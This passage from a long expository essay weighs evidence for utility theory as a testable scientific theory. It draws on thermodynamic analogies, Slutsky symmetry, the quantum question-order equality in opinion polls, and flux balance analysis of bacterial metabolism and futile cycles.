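It answers his worry in principle, but how strongly a failed search would count against the theory depends on how thorough the search is. Suppose a bacterium's wasteful-looking reaction must have a hidden use if utility theory is right about the bacterium, and has none if the theory is wrong. If a search would discover a real use only 30 per cent of the time, finding nothing multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 0.7, which is very weak evidence against it. If the search would succeed 95 per cent of the time, finding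 nothing divides the odds by 20.

A use may also be too easy to find. The engine inspector is looking for 50 joules or a particular temperature, while a biologist looking for "something useful" could accept almost anything. Wentworth's fallback would be a better test if he specified the kind of benefit and roughly how large it must be to offset the wasted energy.

Shimi also doubted that Carnot's limit was the right place to attack thermodynamics, since a critic who ignored the detailed mechanisms would only try what everyone else had tried. But those failed attempts are part of the reason to trust the limit. Inventors have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, often with money at stake, and physicists have tested the laws behind the limit in many other ways. Utility theory has no comparable record outside economics, and within economics, people's choices in Allais's gambles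 contradict it. Someone who sees the theory fail in a new domain therefore has less reason to assume a hidden cause than Vaniver has with the engine.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers have tried this kind of rescue twice with Newton's law of gravity, and it worked once. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the large planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked.

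When Le Verrier found the small excess in Mercury's motion, he proposed the same explanation. A planet closer to the Sun, or a group of smaller bodies, might be pulling on Mercury. In 1859 a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier worked out an orbit for it. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and searched for it repeatedly during eclipses. Two observers thought they saw something in 1878, but nobody could confirm it, and eclipse photographs from the early 1900s showed nothing large enough to explain the excess.

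Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan looked equally good when he made them. Both kept Newton's law, revised a side assumption and gave astronomers a place to look. In Lakatos's terms, the Neptune proposal was progressive. The Vulcan proposal also led to new predictions, but they failed. Some astronomers then suggested that the missing matter was dust, which is much harder to rule out than a planet.

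Lakatos made up a story to show how far a scientist can go to protect a law. An astronomer sees a planet stray from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation and suggests that an undiscovered planet is pulling on it. When nobody can see that planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion is testable, but no single failure forces him to give up the law. Lakatos therefore judged whole series of adjustments rather than each one alone.

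For Wentworth's bacteria, this means counting how often biologists find the expected benefit. If they investigate twenty reactions that look wasteful and find a measurable benefit of the expected kind in eighteen, utility theory has led them to eighteen discoveries. If they find one in only two and explain away the rest, the theory has done no better than the Vulcan hypothesis. The count has to include failures, which people are less likely to publish.

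### Utility as a potential

The second comparison with physics concerns round trips. If a hiker carries a 10-kilogram pack up a 100-metre hill, she does about 9,800 joules of work on it against gravity, whichever path she takes. Gravity does the same amount of work on the pack on the way down, so the total for any round trip is zero. We can therefore assign each place a number, the pack's potential energy there, and the work needed to move the pack between two places is the difference between their numbers. Physicists call a force with this property conservative. Friction isn't conservative. Someone who pushes a crate around a room and back to its corner works against friction the whole way, so numbers assigned to places on the floor can't account for the total work.

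We can treat trades in the same way. Suppose Ben owns a camera. He would pay at most $30 to swap it for a guitar, and at most another $50 to swap the guitar for a bicycle. He would need to receive at least $80 to swap the bicycle back for the camera. His payments around the loop sum to 30 + 50 − 80 = 0, so we can give the camera a utility of 0, the guitar 30 and the bicycle 80, in dollars.

Suppose he would accept $60 for the last swap. The sum is 30 + 50 − 60 = 20, so a dealer can take up to $20 from him on every round. No set of utilities fits these amounts, because the camera would have to be worth both 0 and 20. Ben still ranks the bicycle above the guitar and the guitar above the camera, so his preferences among the three objects are not circular like Ann's. Only the amounts he would pay or accept are inconsistent.

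With ten goods there are 45 pairs, so we could ask Ben for 45 prices. If he has a utility function of this kind, nine numbers determine all 45 prices, because we can set the utility of one good to zero. The other 36 prices are predictions, and any of them could be wrong.

The sums have to be zero only if paying doesn't change how much Ben cares about money. If he is nearly broke by the second swap, he may offer less for the bicycle without being incoherent. Heat also doesn't have to add up to zero around a cycle, since the ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules and releases 600. But dividing each amount by the temperature at which it flows gives 1,000/500 − 600/300 = 0, which is why entropy is a potential even though heat is not. Similarly, if we multiply each of Ben's small payments by the value of an extra dollar to him at that moment, the weighted payments have to add up to zero. The numbers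 λ(t) in Afriat's theorem are these weights.

Economists call the question of whether such weights exist the integrability problem. The weights always exist when there are only two goods and preferences change smoothly. In a 1906 review of Vilfredo Pareto's economics textbook, the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that they may not exist when there are three or more goods.

### Tea, coffee and symmetry

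To check whether a force is conservative, physicists don't have to try every round trip. In a region without holes, it's enough that the sideways force changes with forward position at the same rate as the forward force changes with sideways position. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky published the corresponding condition for shoppers in 1915:

∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂m = ∂xⱼ/∂pᵢ + xᵢ · ∂xⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i that the shopper buys, pⱼ is the price of good j, and m is her budget. A price rise makes her poorer, and the second term on each side corrects for this.

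Suppose a household buys 200 grams of tea and 500 grams of coffee a week. If the price of tea rises by $1 a kilo, the household buys 9 grams more coffee, and its usual tea costs 20 cents more a week. If an extra dollar to spend would add 5 grams of coffee, compensating the household with 20 cents would add 1 gram, for a total increase of 10 grams. By Slutsky's condition, a rise of $1 a kilo in the price of coffee, with compensation, must also increase tea purchases by 10 grams. That compensation would be 50 cents a week. If an extra dollar would add 8 grams of tea, the 50 cents accounts for 4 of the 10 grams, so without compensation the household should buy 6 grams more tea.

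Few shopkeepers would guess that number, or that the two compensated effects should match at all. Unlike the prediction that people buy less of something when its price rises, the prediction that they match follows from the existence of a utility function, and Becker's random shoppers were not already known to satisfy it. It's close to what Ngo asked for, and economists could test it only long after Slutsky derived it.

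The early results went against the theory of demand. Laurits Christensen, Dale Jorgenson and Lawrence Lau tested it in 1975 on American spending from 1929 to 1972 and rejected it. But figures for a whole country need not satisfy symmetry even if every household does. The usual statistical test also rejected symmetry much too often when it was true, especially with many goods, as James Meisner showed in 1979.

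In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori used Canadian household surveys to test symmetry, and rejected it for couples but not for people living alone. That fits the view that couples bargain over what to buy. Browning and Chiappori also derived a weaker condition that couples should satisfy if they bargain efficiently, and the couples' purchases did not violate it.

This rescue is more like positing Neptune than positing Vulcan. The failed prediction pointed to a specific side assumption, that a household has a single utility function, which could be tested because the survey recorded how many people lived in each household. People living alone could have failed the test too. They may have passed partly because the test had low power, but the explanation does predict the difference between them and larger households.

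### What the thermometer adds

In one respect, the comparison with physics makes utility theory look better than it is. The inspector can measure 500 K and 300 K before anyone starts the engine, and she would get the same readings without the engine. But we calculated Ben's utilities of 0, 30 and 80 from his own trades, so it is unsurprising if they fit those trades.

Temperature isn't entirely independent of engines either, since Lord Kelvin defined his scale by the efficiency of an ideal heat engine. But a gas thermometer closely matches that scale, and the inspector can carry it from one engine to the next. Utilities can work the same way if we measure them in one set of choices and use them to predict another, as with the game-show contestant's car and holiday. But each chooser needs a separate measurement, which may be out of date by the following week, and utility has no reference point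 that is the same for everyone, as the melting point of ice is for temperature.

An investigator can avoid some of this difficulty by testing for the pattern that any utility function must produce. Cooper, Russell and Samuelson (2004) did this for choices involving risk in *Testing the expected utility maximization hypothesis with limited experimental data*. Samuelson had drawn on thermodynamics since his student days, and physicists often need to know whether a set of measured curves could have come from a single underlying function. The three economists derived an equation, which they call the St Robert equation, for the curves connecting gambles that an expected-utility maximiser likes equally. They also gave conditions for working with an incomplete set of curves, which matters because an experiment can trace only a few.

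A numerical example shows the kind of restriction involved. A fair coin pays Clara x dollars on heads and y dollars on tails. For several values of x and y, we ask how many cents of the tails payment she would give up for one more cent on heads. Under expected utility, this rate is u′(x)/u′(y), where u′ is the extra utility of a little more money. It is a number that depends only on x divided by one that depends only on y, so three rates determine a fourth. If her utility is the square root of money, her answers are:

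| | Tails pays $225 | Tails pays $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads pays $100 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Heads pays $400 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

We could have predicted the 0.75 from the other three rates, as 1.5 × 1.5/3, without knowing anything about square roots. Suppose instead that she is a pessimist who gives the worse outcome twice as much weight as the better one. Heads is the worse outcome in every case except the bottom left, so her other three rates double to 3, 6 and 3, and we would predict 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 for the bottom left. She would answer 0.375, so the test detects the difference without anyone measuring her utilities first.

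Expected utility can also fail at a more basic level. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together, for each subject separately, without assuming a particular form of utility function. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence, the axiom that Allais attacked, were small compared with departures from two simpler requirements: having a complete and transitive ranking, and preferring a gamble that gives a better chance of reaching every level of winnings. This is a problem for most of the theories that economists have built since Allais to replace expected utility, because they relax independence but keep the other two requirements.

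### A prediction borrowed from quantum theory

Psychologists have used mathematics from another part of physics to derive a prediction about opinion polls that has no adjustable numbers. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first. Clinton's rating was 50 per cent when his question came first and 57 per cent when it came second, while Gore's was 68 per cent when his came first and 60 per cent when it came second.

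Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, explained such effects with the probability rules of quantum mechanics. They represent a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1. "Yes" and "no" to the Clinton question are two directions at right angles, and "yes" and "no" to the Gore question are another pair at right angles, tilted relative to the first. The probability of each answer is the square of the arrow's length along that answer's direction. Giving an answer moves the arrow onto that direction, which changes the probabilities for the next question.

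In one illustration, the two pairs are 45 degrees apart. The person has a 70 per cent chance of saying yes to Clinton if that question comes first, and a 96 per cent chance of saying yes to Gore if the Gore question does. After any first answer, the arrow lies halfway between the two possible second answers, so each has a 50 per cent chance. If Clinton comes first, the chance of two yeses is 35 per cent and the chance of two noes is 15 per cent. If Gore comes first, the chances are 48 and 2 per cent. In both orders, the two figures add up to 50 per cent.

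Wang and Busemeyer proved that this holds for any number of dimensions and called it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". The probability that someone gives the same answer to both questions must not depend on which comes first, provided that nothing except the first answer affects the second. In the notation of the theory, A and B are the operations that project the arrow onto "yes" to each question, and the probability of matching answers in the order A, B comes from

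ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

The right-hand side stays the same if we swap A and B, even when AB and BA are different.

The Clinton and Gore poll fits this closely. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, the percentages were:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| No to both | 28.86 | 21.30 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.47 | 2.55 |
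| Yes to Gore only | 17.67 | 19.91 |

The first two rows each changed by more than 7 points, but their total changed by only about 0.3.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, extended the test to two laboratory experiments and 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each. According to Inside Science, four of the surveys were Gallup polls and 66 came from the Pew Research Center. The main statistical test used only the Pew surveys, because earlier researchers had picked out the Gallup polls for their order effects. Question order clearly affected the answers across these surveys (p = 0.0004), but the departures from the equality were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.46).

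Pollsters had collected the answers before the psychologists tested the equality, but nobody had used those answers to adjust the equality, so they were use-novel in Worrall's sense. The test was less severe than the number of surveys suggests, because the equality can't fail by more than the size of the order effect, which was small in most of the surveys. Only 17 of the 72 studies had an order effect above 10 percentage points by the researchers' measure. The laboratory experiments had little statistical power. In one of them, with just over a hundred people in each order, the two totals differed by 7.6 points, but a difference would have needed to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant.

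The results of one Gallup poll in 1999 violated the equality by a wide margin. Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When the Rose question came first, 34 per cent of people gave different answers for the two men, compared with 19 per cent when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the wording. Before each question, the interviewer explained why that player was banned, so both the first answer and the added information could affect the second answer.

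This is a fallback prediction in Wentworth's sense. Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts the failure, but the poll was more than ten years old when they named the exception. However, the violated assumption is part of their derivation, and the extra information is visible in the questionnaire. The explanation also implies that the equality should fail when another question comes between the two, and Inside Science reports that it did.

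### Classical models with the same prediction

Wang and colleagues knew of no existing psychological theory that implied the equality and accounted for the order effects, and they challenged other researchers to find one. David Kellen and colleagues responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a class of models in which people sometimes repeat their first answer.

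The simplest version needs only ordinary probability. Suppose 45 per cent of people trust both politicians, 5 per cent trust only Clinton, 25 per cent trust only Gore and 25 per cent trust neither. Everybody answers the first question honestly. On the second, one person in five repeats their first answer and the rest answer honestly. If Clinton comes first, 46 per cent say yes twice and 30 per cent say no twice. If Gore comes first, the figures are 50 and 26 per cent. Both orders give 76 per cent matching answers, because the repeaters always match and the same proportion of the others match in either order.

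This version always brings the two ratings closer together. That fits the data for Clinton and Gore, but in a 1995 Gallup poll the ratings of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole moved further apart when their questions came second. Kellen and colleagues needed their broader class of models for such cases, and they report that it accounts for all the data about as well as the quantum model does. They also object to treating all survey respondents as alike, because this can lead researchers to reject some classical models that are true.

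The same surveys now support the quantum model less. When nobody could think of another reason for the equality, it seemed very unlikely to hold without the quantum model. It is much less surprising if simple repetition also produces it. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) therefore describes a success as compatible with both accounts. A failure would rule out only models in which each answer is a projection, because quantum theory allows more general kinds of measurement.

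In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts derive the equality from a different classical model. In this model, people judge how likely something is by sampling and counting memories, some of which they misread. The memories they counted for the first question are more active, so more likely to be sampled again for the second. The model also predicts the direction of the order effect, which the quantum model has to estimate from the data. Asking one question first should raise agreement with the second if the two are positively associated and lower it if they are negatively associated. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.41 across the studies and 0.71 among the 17 with large order effects. But Costello and Watts calculated the association partly from the same answers as the order effect, so some correlation would have appeared by chance.

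Their better evidence comes from another kind of task, where the two theories disagree. When people estimate the probabilities of two events, A and B, their estimates for A and for B add up, on average, to the same total as their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", as ordinary probability requires. But their estimates for "A and B" and "A but not B" add up to more than their estimate for A. Random misreading explains both results. It shrinks every estimate towards the middle, then adds roughly the same amount, d. The added amounts cancel when two estimates are compared with two others, but one d remains when two are compared with one. Costello and Watts argue that the quantum model can't produce this pattern, but their argument assumes that the chance of a person saying yes to a statement reflects how probable the person thinks it is.

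The quantum model also makes a risky prediction about what happens when the first question is asked again. In the 45-degree example, someone who says that Clinton is honest and then answers the Gore question has only an even chance of calling Clinton honest a second time. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, expected people to repeat their first answer for many questions, and thought that standard quantum theory could not account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer, a co-author of that paper, later tested this with Wang on 325 participants, using 12 sets of issues already known to show order effects. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) reported that the findings went against the earlier claims.

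## A worked prediction about bacterial metabolism

Wentworth made his prediction about bacteria in the comments under Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation. Bacteria need energy, amino acids, fats for their membranes and other resources, and they can often convert one substance into another and back again. Each conversion is useful when the substance it starts from is plentiful. Running both reactions at once usually only uses up energy. Biologists call this a futile cycle, and most people would guess that a bacterium avoids it by shutting down one of the two reactions.

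Wentworth extended this guess to any number of reactions. He predicted that at any given time we can assign each metabolite a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose reactants are worth more in total than its products. Metabolites are the small molecules that a cell's reactions use or make, including those that carry energy. More than one set of values may work. Cells control most reactions through enzymes, the proteins that speed them up, so suppressing a reaction usually means withholding its enzyme. A cell can't do much about spontaneous reactions except keep the reactants apart.

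He expected few exceptions in metabolism but many in cells' signalling networks, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and his values leave out what information is worth.

This first prediction involves no risk. To apply expected utility, Wentworth considered resources an organism stores, such as fat. He predicted that the value of a stored resource that isn't in use should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments that might come next, with consistent weights. He described this second prediction as less fleshed out. He had seen no data on either, so he offered both as advance predictions.

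### Shadow prices

Biologists already had a method that leads to the first prediction. In flux balance analysis, as Töpfer, Kleessen and Nikoloski (2015), in *Integration of metabolomics data into metabolic networks*, describe it, researchers list a cell's reactions, assume that the cell has some goal, and calculate how fast each reaction should run. For microbes the goal is usually growth. The problem is to

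maximise v(growth) subject to Sv = 0 and 0 ≤ v(j) ≤ u(j)

Here v(j) is the flux, or rate, of reaction j, and u(j) is its highest possible rate. The table S lists how many molecules of each metabolite each reaction makes, with a minus sign for those it uses. The condition Sv = 0 means the cell makes each internal metabolite exactly as fast as it uses it. A reversible reaction counts as two reactions, one in each direction.

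Every problem of this kind has a second problem attached to it, called its dual, whose solution gives each metabolite a shadow price. This is how much the best attainable growth would change if the cell received one more unit of that metabolite per hour. If π(i) is the shadow price of metabolite i, then at the optimum every ordinary reaction j that is running below its highest rate satisfies

Σ π(i) · S(i,j) ≤ 0, with equality if v(j) > 0

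The sum is the value of the products minus the value of the reactants. The cell could grow faster by running a reaction more if its sum were positive, or by running it less if its sum were negative and it was already running. So the sum is zero for reactions in use, and reactions with a negative sum carry no flux, as Wentworth predicted. There are two exceptions. The sum may be positive for a reaction already at its highest rate, and it may be negative for a reaction the researcher forces to run, as some do with a reaction that burns energy for the cell's upkeep.

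In a small example network, a cell can take in 12 units of food an hour. It can turn each unit into a building block, A, or burn it for energy, which yields 4 units by one route and 3 by a less efficient one. One unit of growth takes one A and 2 units of energy. The cell can also turn A into a related molecule, B, using one unit of energy, and turn B back into A without using any.

The best plan is to turn 8 units of food into A and burn 4 for 16 units of energy, which allows 8 units of growth. The shadow price of food is 2/3, because an extra unit would allow another 2/3 of a unit of growth. The shadow price of A is also 2/3, and that of energy is 1/6.

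| Reaction | Value used | Value made | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food → A | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Food → 4 energy | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Food → 3 energy | 2/3 | 1/2 | No |
| A + 2 energy → growth | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A + energy → B | 5/6 | 2/3 to 5/6 | No |
| B → A | 2/3 to 5/6 | 2/3 | No |

Any value of B from 2/3 to 5/6 works here, and the last two reactions together lose 1/6 whichever we choose. If B appears in the surroundings, the cell should turn it into A, so B is worth 2/3 and making it from A loses value. If the cell needs B for growth and has to make it, B is worth 5/6 and turning it back into A loses value. The 12 units of food are worth 12 × 2/3 = 8, which equals the growth rate. *Flux networks in metabolic graphs* (2008) gives this equality between the limited nutrients' total shadow value and maximum growth for full-sized metabolic models.

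### What the prediction rules out

As Wentworth worded it, the prediction rules out much less than it appears to. If every metabolite has a value of zero, no reaction loses value, whatever the cell does. Economists had the same problem, since any purchase is consistent with the preferences of a shopper who likes all baskets equally.

We could require every running reaction to gain value, which excludes the zeros. Suppose a cell nevertheless runs a futile cycle. One reaction turns A and ATP, the molecule that carries most of a cell's energy, into B and ADP, which is ATP with its energy spent. The other turns B back into A. Water and phosphate also take part, but we can leave them out if the cell has plenty of both. The two reactions require

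V(A) + V(ATP) < V(B) + V(ADP) and V(B) < V(A)

where V is a metabolite's value. Adding these and cancelling A and B gives V(ATP) < V(ADP). The cycle doesn't contradict the prediction. It only implies that ATP is worth less than ADP, which sounds absurd, but Wentworth's wording doesn't forbid it.

We can find such values for any set of chemical reactions, including those outside living things, such as the burning of a candle or the rusting of a nail. Each substance in a mixture has a chemical potential, which measures how much free energy a little more of it would add. At constant temperature and pressure, a reaction can run only in the direction that lowers the mixture's total free energy. So if we define each substance's value as minus its chemical potential, a reaction can run only if it increases total value.

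The futile cycle also passes the test. Turning ATP into ADP releases about 50 kilojoules per mole in a living cell. Suppose the first reaction releases 20 of these and the second releases 30. If A and ADP have a value of 0, ATP is worth −50 and B is worth −30. The first reaction raises the total value from −50 to −30, and the second raises it from −30 to 0, even though the cycle uses up ATP with no benefit to the cell. The mathematics of shadow prices isn't specific to living things either. *A variational principle for computing nonequilibrium fluxes and potentials* (2011) obtains chemical potentials from the dual of an optimisation problem.

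Forbidding negative values isn't enough to fix this, because chemical reactions conserve mass. Adding the same large amount to the value of every gram of every substance makes all the values positive without changing what any reaction gains or loses. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) recounts that von Neumann forbade negative prices in his model of a growing economy.

The prediction requires ATP to be worth more than ADP whenever a shortage of energy is limiting growth. This condition adapts the more-is-better assumption to cells. It contradicts the inequality that the futile cycle requires, and it rules out the values taken from chemical potentials, which were −50 for ATP and 0 for ADP. An investigator can check whether the condition applies by giving the cells more food and seeing whether they grow faster. Wentworth probably assumed something similar, since he described his predictions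 as claims that organisms don't waste resources.

This kind of condition gives the prediction definite content, which the biologist Liebermeister had worked out seven years earlier. *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes* (2014) gives each metabolite an "economic potential" and shows that suitable potentials exist exactly when the running reactions contain no futile mode. A futile mode is a set of running reactions that could keep going in the same directions on their own without contributing to the cell's goal. The prediction is therefore that cells run no wasteful loops, however long or complicated.

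His derivation starts from the burden that enzymes place on a cell. In a companion paper, *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks* (2014), he reasoned that if a cell has the best possible enzyme levels, every enzyme in it provides enough benefit to offset its burden. A running reaction therefore has to gain enough value to offset its enzyme's burden, whereas in the small network it only had to break even. Fluxes go from lower to higher economic potential, while thermodynamics makes them go from higher to lower chemical potential.

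Utility theory predicts that cells won't run wasteful loops, such as one that turns A into B, B into C and C back into A. But a loop that does this without using anything else is also physically impossible, so its absence from a cell isn't evidence for the theory. Only loops that consume something else can test the prediction.

Shadow prices also behave differently from real chemical potentials. Warren and Jones (2007) pointed out in *Duality, thermodynamics, and the linear programming problem in constraint-based models of metabolism* that when a reaction runs, its products have the same total shadow price as its reactants, but free energy always falls. They computed shadow prices for a model of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing on glucose. Most were positive, and larger molecules tended to have higher ones, because a complex molecule is worth roughly the sum of its parts.

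### Calculated values and measured cells

These values come from a model, so biologists have compared them with measurements. *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth* (Reznik, Mehta and Segrè, 2013) uses data from an earlier experiment on yeast. The experimenters had grown the yeast at several steady rates with limited glucose, nitrogen or phosphate, and had measured many metabolites inside the cells. If a scarce metabolite becomes more abundant as the cells grow faster, it was probably limiting growth.

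Metabolites with higher calculated values did tend to limit growth more. The rank correlation was 0.74 for nitrogen shortage, 0.66 for phosphate and 0.59 for glucose, though only seven metabolites were identified clearly enough to use in the glucose experiment. (Reznik and colleagues give shadow prices the opposite sign, so their correlations are negative.) The main exception under glucose shortage was the amino acid glutamate. The model assigned value to it, but it became scarcer as growth sped up.

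Nobody fitted the model to these data, so they are use-novel, but the test is not very severe. Most of the limiting metabolites under nitrogen shortage were amino acids, which contain nitrogen, so counting nitrogen atoms would probably have picked out many of the same ones. The comparison also doesn't check whether loss-making reactions are off, because flux balance analysis already assumes they are.

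Reznik and colleagues then reasoned that a cell should tightly control its most valuable metabolites. After a sudden change in food, the more valuable metabolites in *E. coli* did fluctuate less, but the correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.37. One exception was fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, which had a high value in the model but fell 15- to 30-fold when researchers removed the glucose. This fall causes another molecule to build up, which the cell uses to take in glucose quickly when it returns. Wentworth expected exceptions like this, in which a metabolite also works as a signal.

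### Which goal fits?

The shadow prices also depend on the researcher's choice of goal, which is a harder problem. In 2007 Robert Schuetz, Lars Kuepfer and Uwe Sauer compared the fluxes predicted by 11 candidate goals with those measured in *E. coli* under six conditions. No single goal worked for all six conditions. Maximising the ATP produced per unit of flux fit best when the bacteria had unlimited glucose and oxygen. When nutrients were scarce, maximising the total yield of ATP or of biomass worked better.

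Five years later, in *Multidimensional optimality of microbial metabolism* (2012), Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues proposed that bacteria trade several goals off against one another. They tested 54 goals against 44 sets of *E. coli* fluxes, which other researchers had measured by feeding the cells labelled carbon. No pair of goals accounted for all the fluxes, but a set of three did: a high yield of ATP, a high yield of biomass, and a low total flux, which saves enzymes. All 44 sets lay close to the Pareto surface, where a cell can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. None was more than 0.025 away, on scales from 0 to 1.

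Three goals can fit many possible results, and Schuetz and colleagues chose these three because they fitted the data. But they also generated 10,000 random sets of fluxes, much as Bronars compared real shoppers with random ones, and the real cells were far closer to the surface. The real cells were still closer when the random sets had no futile cycles. Eight other species of bacteria were also close to the surface, although the goals had been chosen based on *E. coli*. One of these species was *Bacillus subtilis*, but its mutants with badly disrupted metabolism lay well below the surface.

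This is good evidence that bacteria use their resources efficiently, but weaker evidence for a single utility function. A point on the Pareto surface is usually the best choice for some weighting of the three goals, and the weighting can differ between conditions. Similarly, any series of purchases is consistent if the shopper's tastes can change each time. To test for a utility function, researchers would have to specify in advance how the weights depend on the conditions.

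Mori, Marinari and De Martino (2019), in *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli's decision between fermentation and respiration*, did something like this for cells that were short of carbon. They derived the formula

growth rate = φ / (ε + w·q + r)

where q is the carbon needed for each unit of growth, ε is the share of the cell's protein that its metabolic enzymes take up for each unit of growth, and w is how much protein it takes to import carbon. The numbers φ and r come from experiments. When carbon is hard to get, w is large, and the cell should save carbon even if this takes more enzymes. When carbon is plentiful, it should save enzymes. So w determines how the cell should weigh the two costs.

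Mori and colleagues compared the resulting curve with protein measurements from *E. coli* growing on lactose. The cells moved along the curve roughly as predicted, from respiration, which saves carbon, to fermentation, which saves enzymes. At high growth rates, the fall in enzyme requirements was about 10 per cent larger than the model predicted, and at growth rates below about 0.6 per hour, the requirements were higher than predicted. They calculated q partly from the same metabolic model, so the data are not fully independent of the theory.

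### Evolution towards a calculated optimum

The most impressive success was a prediction about evolution. Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson reported in 2002 that *E. coli* grew about as fast as flux balance analysis predicted on several foods, but much more slowly than predicted on glycerol. They then kept growing it on glycerol, repeatedly transferring some of the cells to fresh medium so that the fastest growers took over. After 40 days, or about 700 generations, the bacteria had reached the predicted growth rate, and they reached it again when the researchers repeated the experiment.

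The prediction was risky, because the bacteria could have stopped well short of the optimum or gone past it. But the experiment also shows that the bacteria maximised growth on glycerol only after selection had acted on them under those conditions.

Selection doesn't always lead to the calculated optimum. In 2013 William Harcombe and colleagues examined *E. coli* populations that had evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations. The populations had started close to the optimum for yield and generally did not get closer. Strains that had lost a gene started further away and did move towards it. Growing fast is different from using food efficiently, and when glucose is plentiful, the fastest-growing cells can outcompete others even if they waste some of it.

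Benjamin Towbin and colleagues tested the same kind of claim in 2017 without waiting for the bacteria to evolve. They varied how strongly *E. coli* expressed its genes for digesting sugars and similar foods, and checked whether the natural level gave the fastest growth. It did in many conditions, but on several foods the cells grew faster at a different level. They described the bacterium's regulation of these genes as a heuristic that often works but sometimes fails.

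### Do reserves support the expected-utility version?

Bacteria also make a lot of protein that they aren't using. In 2016 Edward O'Brien, José Utrilla and Palsson combined protein measurements with a model of *E. coli* and estimated that in some environments nearly half of the cell's protein, by mass, was not being used. The burden of making this protein explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in growth rates across 16 environments. Bacteria that evolve in a constant environment often grow faster by making less unused protein.

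This seems to count against the claim that bacteria maximise growth, but it might support Wentworth's second prediction. Much of the unused protein would help the cell use another food or survive stress. In 2017, Matteo Mori and colleagues studied one such reserve, the extra ribosomes that starving *E. coli* cells keep. Ribosomes make protein, so a cell with spare ones can start growing sooner when food arrives. Mori and colleagues derived how large the reserve should be in bacteria that alternate between starvation and plenty, based on how long the periods of plenty last.

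Schuetz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the fluxes. The cells were slightly below the Pareto surface, where switching to other conditions took smaller adjustments than it would from the surface itself. Some bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate had become fast at switching to acetate. The trade-off implied that their fluxes on the two foods should have become more alike, and measurements on 15 clones agreed with this prediction.

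These results show that bacteria behave as if the future matters, but Wentworth's prediction is more specific. Suppose a cell faces either a feast or a famine. A spare ribosome is worth 6 in a feast and nothing in a famine, while a unit of stored sugar is worth 1 in a feast and 5 in a famine. If the cell will give up at most 1.5 units of growth to keep a spare ribosome, its weight on a feast is 1.5/6 = 0.25. If the weights add up to 1, its weight on a famine is 0.75, and a unit of sugar must be worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. A cell that would give up 2 units of growth for the ribosome but still valued the sugar at 4 would be using different weights for the two resources.

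Data on one reserve can't test the prediction, because some forecast will always justify that reserve. A test needs at least two reserves and an independent measurement of what each is worth in each environment. None of these studies made that comparison. They support Wentworth's kind of explanation, that unused protein is useful later, but they don't show that bacteria weigh the future consistently.

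### Futile cycles in living cells

Futile cycles are the clearest trial of Wentworth's fallback prediction, that apparent waste will turn out to be useful.

The best-known candidate is the cycle in the earlier inequalities. One enzyme uses ATP to turn fructose 6-phosphate into fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, and another turns it back. In *E. coli*, experiments with labelled glucose in the early 1980s found little if any cycling, which is what the main prediction requires.

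Bumblebees run this cycle in their flight muscles, which have to be warm before the bee can take off. In 1973 Michael Clark and colleagues measured its rate. In resting bees it was 10.4 micromoles per minute per gram of muscle at 5°C, 0.48 at 21°C and zero at 27°C. It was also zero during flight, when the muscles warm themselves. This is the pattern one would expect if the cycle's purpose were to produce heat.

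But the cycle produces little heat. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules and recharges about 30 moles of ATP, so each mole of ATP that the cycle uses leads to about 93 kilojoules of heat. At 10.4 micromoles per minute, the cycle produces 16 milliwatts per gram, a small fraction of what a shivering bee produces. James Staples and colleagues measured the enzymes in several North American species in 2004 and concluded that the cycle doesn't contribute much to warming them.

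Brown fat is a clearer case. Its cells pump protons across a membrane and let them leak back through a protein called UCP1, which releases the energy as heat. In 1997, Sven Enerbäck and colleagues showed that mice without the protein have trouble keeping warm when suddenly exposed to cold.

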